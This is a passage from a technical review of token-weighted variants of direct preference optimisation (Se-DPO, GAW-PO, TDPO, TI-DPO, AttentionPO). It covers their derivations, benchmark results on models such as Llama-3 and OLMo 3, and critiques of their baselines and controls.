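$$\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\frac{\hat r_t}{c_t},$$

up to an offset. The derivation therefore calls for dividing by the weight, but the loss multiplies by it. Huang and colleagues interpret a high weight as a stricter penalty, which agrees with the algebra. Se-DPO may still work, since a larger weight does push harder on a token at each step, but the derivation doesn't explain why it should.

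The network can also enlarge the margin without changing the language model. Suppose one token in a ten-token chosen response has a reward of 0.5 and the others have none. With equal weights, the total is 0.5. If the network puts all the weight on that token, its weight is 10 and the total is 5, although the weights still average 1. If the rejected response's total is zero, the sigmoid factor falls from 0.38 to 0.007, much as it would with a larger $\beta$. A fair comparison with DPO therefore requires tuning $\beta$ for both methods.

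Zhao, Wang and Wu had each model answer each UltraFeedback prompt five times and used a reward model, PairRM or ArmoRM, to pick the best and worst answers. The table shows the DPO score first, then the Se-DPO score. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are not length-controlled.

| Model and reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
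| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are large. Longer answers explain little of the AlpacaEval gain. With ArmoRM data, the 8B model's answers were 21% longer than with DPO, but its length-controlled score was 9.2 points higher. The lead over TGDPO, which takes token rewards from a separately trained model, was smaller, and TGDPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 with the 3B Llama and on Arena-Hard with Gemma.

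The 8B models' MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 and 1.3 points. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 3.9 in mathematics, 4.5 in reasoning and 4.6 in coding. Zhao, Wang and Wu don't give DPO's scores by category, so it's unclear whether Se-DPO caused the low scores.

The paper tests whether the token weights need to change during training by freezing them at the end of the 4% warm-up. With ArmoRM data, the 8B model then scored 41.2 on AlpacaEval 2, only slightly above DPO's 40.8. But the learning rate takes 10% of training to reach its maximum, so the frozen weights come from a model that has barely changed. Fixed weights from a finished DPO run would be a stronger baseline.

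Warm-up length had an erratic effect. On the 3B Llama, Se-DPO scored 22.1 on Arena-Hard with no warm-up, 28.8 with 4%, 22.8 with 20% and 25.2 with 50%. Two of these scores are below DPO's 23.2. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or scores vary by several points between runs, and we would need repeated runs to determine which.

Se-DPO adds only 6.85% to training time. Zhao, Wang and Wu didn't try random or shuffled weights, so their experiments don't show that Se-DPO's gains come from weighting the right tokens.

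### GAW-PO: weights from overlapping gradients

Dutulescu and colleagues object that a token's importance doesn't tell us what happens to the chosen response when training pushes that token down. Their method, GAW-PO, keeps every chosen token's weight at 1 and weights only the rejected tokens. With these weights, the change in the chosen log-likelihood after one small step is

$$\Delta z_w\approx\eta d\Big(\|s_w\|^2-\sum_t\omega_t\,g_t\cdot s_w\Big),$$

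where the sum runs over the rejected tokens. A rejected token whose gradient has a positive dot product with $s_w$ pulls the chosen response down, so the method gives such tokens less weight. It computes all the weights before training:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to the starting model. The adapter is never trained. It only provides a space of about 160 million dimensions for measuring gradients, compared with seven billion for the whole model.
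2. For each chosen response, add up the token gradients after dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. Call the result $g^+_{\text{pair}}$.
3. Average these vectors over the whole dataset to get $g^+_{\text{global}}$.
4. For each rejected token, take the dot product of its gradient with both vectors and keep the larger one, $a_t=\max(g_t\cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\ g_t\cdot g^+_{\text{global}})$.
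5. Turn this number into a weight, $\omega_t=\sigma\big(-a_t/\max_{t'}|a_{t'}|\big)$.

Forward-mode differentiation computes the dot products for all tokens of a response in one pass, without storing each token's gradient. Computing them for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but the resulting weights can be reused for any number of runs.

The input to the sigmoid in the last formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe conflicting tokens as keeping weights close to 1, the value in DPO. A token with no overlap gets 0.5, and the average weight was 0.489. GAW-PO therefore redistributes the push among the rejected tokens and also roughly halves it. The halving alone fits the two-coefficient form, with a ratio of about 2.

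The token that decides the preference does not always get the highest weight. When the model strongly favors a third word, the gradients of "open" and "closed" can overlap, as shown earlier. This overlap lowers the weight of "closed", even though "closed" is the only wrong word.

#### The comparison with DPO

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99%, compared with 41.34% for TIS-DPO, 41.02% for DPO and 39.86% for the starting model. It scored highest on eight benchmarks but scored 3.5 points lower than DPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

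In this comparison, GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO used $2\times10^{-6}$. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained both at $10^{-5}$ and varied $\beta$, the two methods behaved similarly at high values of $\beta$, including the $0.1$ used in the main comparison. The learning rate may therefore account for much of the 0.97-point lead.

The difference at low $\beta$ is much larger. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached 47.82% at 0.002, above DPO's best. DPO may fail at $\beta=0.002$ because its coefficient doesn't fall to half its value at zero margin until the margin reaches about 550, so training keeps pushing on both responses with nearly full and equal strength.

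#### Equal and random weights

Dutulescu and colleagues trained two control models at $\beta=0.002$, one with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token and the other with random weights between 0 and 1. Most papers on token weighting lack such a control. The next table compares these models with GAW-PO and with a variant that divides the chosen gradients into two clusters and uses their averages in place of $g^+_{\text{global}}$. HumanEval+ is a programming test.

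| Weights on rejected tokens | Average | HumanEval+ | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 | 76.63 |
| GAW-PO, two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 67.24 | 76.81 |
| Equal (0.489) | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 | 76.61 |

Weighting tokens equally prevented most of the damage. The loss is then DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, as in Flex-DPO, so changing one coefficient took the model from near collapse to a score of 45.73%. That is also well above every score in the main comparison, where $\beta$ was 0.1.

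Token-specific weights added another 2.09 points, or 1.0 if HumanEval+ is excluded. The HumanEval+ result is hard to interpret because the two-cluster variant also uses gradient-based weights, yet scored about the same as equal weights on that test. BBH gives clearer evidence because both gradient-based versions beat equal weights by more than 2 points, and the standard deviations over three runs were all below 1. On MATH, the choice of weights made no difference.

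The random control is harsher than it needs to be, because its weights range from 0 to 1, while GAW-PO's range only from 0.27 to 0.73. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights within each response would keep their spread and change only which token gets which weight. Testing other equal weights would also help, since 0.489 is unlikely to be the best value and a better one might close part of the remaining gap.

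### TDPO adds a KL term instead of weights

Papers often group TDPO with these methods, but it weights all tokens equally. In the version usually used for comparison, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TDPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\tilde m-\alpha\beta(D_l-D_w)\big),$$

where $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the summed KL divergences described earlier, for the chosen and rejected responses, and no gradient flows through $D_w$.

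The effect of $D_l$ is easiest to see in the logits. At a position where the rejected response has token $v$, let $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the trained and reference models' predictions. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logits is $p-p_{\text{ref}}$, so the direct pushes, without the common coefficient, are

$$\text{DPO: }\ -\mathbf 1_v+p,\qquad \text{TDPO: }\ -\mathbf 1_v+(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}.$$

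The $+p$ term in DPO's push on the logits produces the squeezing effect, and TDPO replaces part of that term with the reference model's prediction. If training has raised the top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, DPO pushes its logit up by 0.9, while TDPO with $\alpha=0.5$ pushes it up by 0.75. TDPO should therefore weaken squeezing, though not on the first step, when the trained model and the reference model make identical predictions.

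In Huang and colleagues' tests, TDPO did much worse than DPO. When training started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B base model, TDPO scored 12.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and DPO scored 22.9%. When it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 37.7% and 49.0%. The comparison probably understates TDPO's performance, because Huang and colleagues tried only two values of $\beta$ for TDPO, whereas the DPO models came from Meng and colleagues' more thorough search.

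### How well the gains hold up

Other groups have tested TI-DPO more than any other token-weighting method, and they found little or no advantage over DPO. The table leaves out Chen and colleagues' DPO run on Mistral-7B because its scores are suspect. The two Llama rows show length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, and the other rows show benchmark averages.

| Study | Starting model | DPO | TI-DPO |
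|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | 26.91 | 27.13 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.80 | 45.07 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 41.02 | 40.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 22.88 | 9.94 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 49.02 | 35.41 |

On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues report average scores of 36.20 for TI-DPO and 36.36 for SimPO, which has no token weights. The model averaged 36.13 before preference training, so this test could hardly have shown a difference between the two methods.

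The starting Llama models scored 9.20 and 33.60, and TI-DPO training changed these scores very little, even though Huang and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and $\beta$. The low scores after training therefore don't show that the weights did harm. Dutulescu and colleagues' runs of TI-DPO and TIS-DPO also include TDPO's KL term, so their scores depend on that term as well as the weights.

AttentionPO's own results against DPO are mixed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO scored 60.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, almost 12 points above DPO, but was 1.9 points behind on Arena-Hard. On the fine-tuned base model, it was 1.3 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval but 11.2 ahead on Arena-Hard.

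Huang and colleagues didn't try random weights, but they did train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with attention weights from the weaker, fine-tuned base model. The AlpacaEval score fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, slightly below DPO's, so the choice of weights clearly matters. It is less certain whether good weights beat equal ones, because they chose $\beta$ for AttentionPO from four values and didn't train a model with equal weights at the same settings.

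### Do the weights find the tokens people would blame?

The evidence on this question is mostly examples. Dutulescu and colleagues show GAW-PO's weights on three rejected responses, where the same token gets a high or low weight depending on its context. In one, the prompt asked for a data structure and no other text, but the response began with the marker that opens a code block, and that marker got a high weight. The same marker got a low weight in another response, where no instruction forbade it. In the third, a chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

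In Se-DPO, variable names tended to get more weight than comment markers in code, and character names got high weights in stories. These choices seem reasonable, but an important token in a rejected response isn't necessarily what was wrong with it. For example, a rejected program may contain an important variable name that is correct and had nothing to do with why the program failed.

Huang and colleagues averaged AttentionPO's weights over every occurrence of a token in the training data. For the fine-tuned base model, the tokens with the highest averages were mainly words such as "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Negative". In a classification task, such a word is often the whole answer, so it makes sense to penalize it heavily when it is wrong. But the weights come from the model's attention while it was choosing between two responses, so they may also be high because these words resemble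 a verdict.

None of these three papers compares its weights with people's judgments of which tokens are at fault. One could insert known errors into correct answers, or have annotators mark the words that made them reject a response, and then measure how often the inserted errors or marked words get the highest weights. Repeating the test with weights based only on token probability would show whether a method finds mistakes or just unlikely words.
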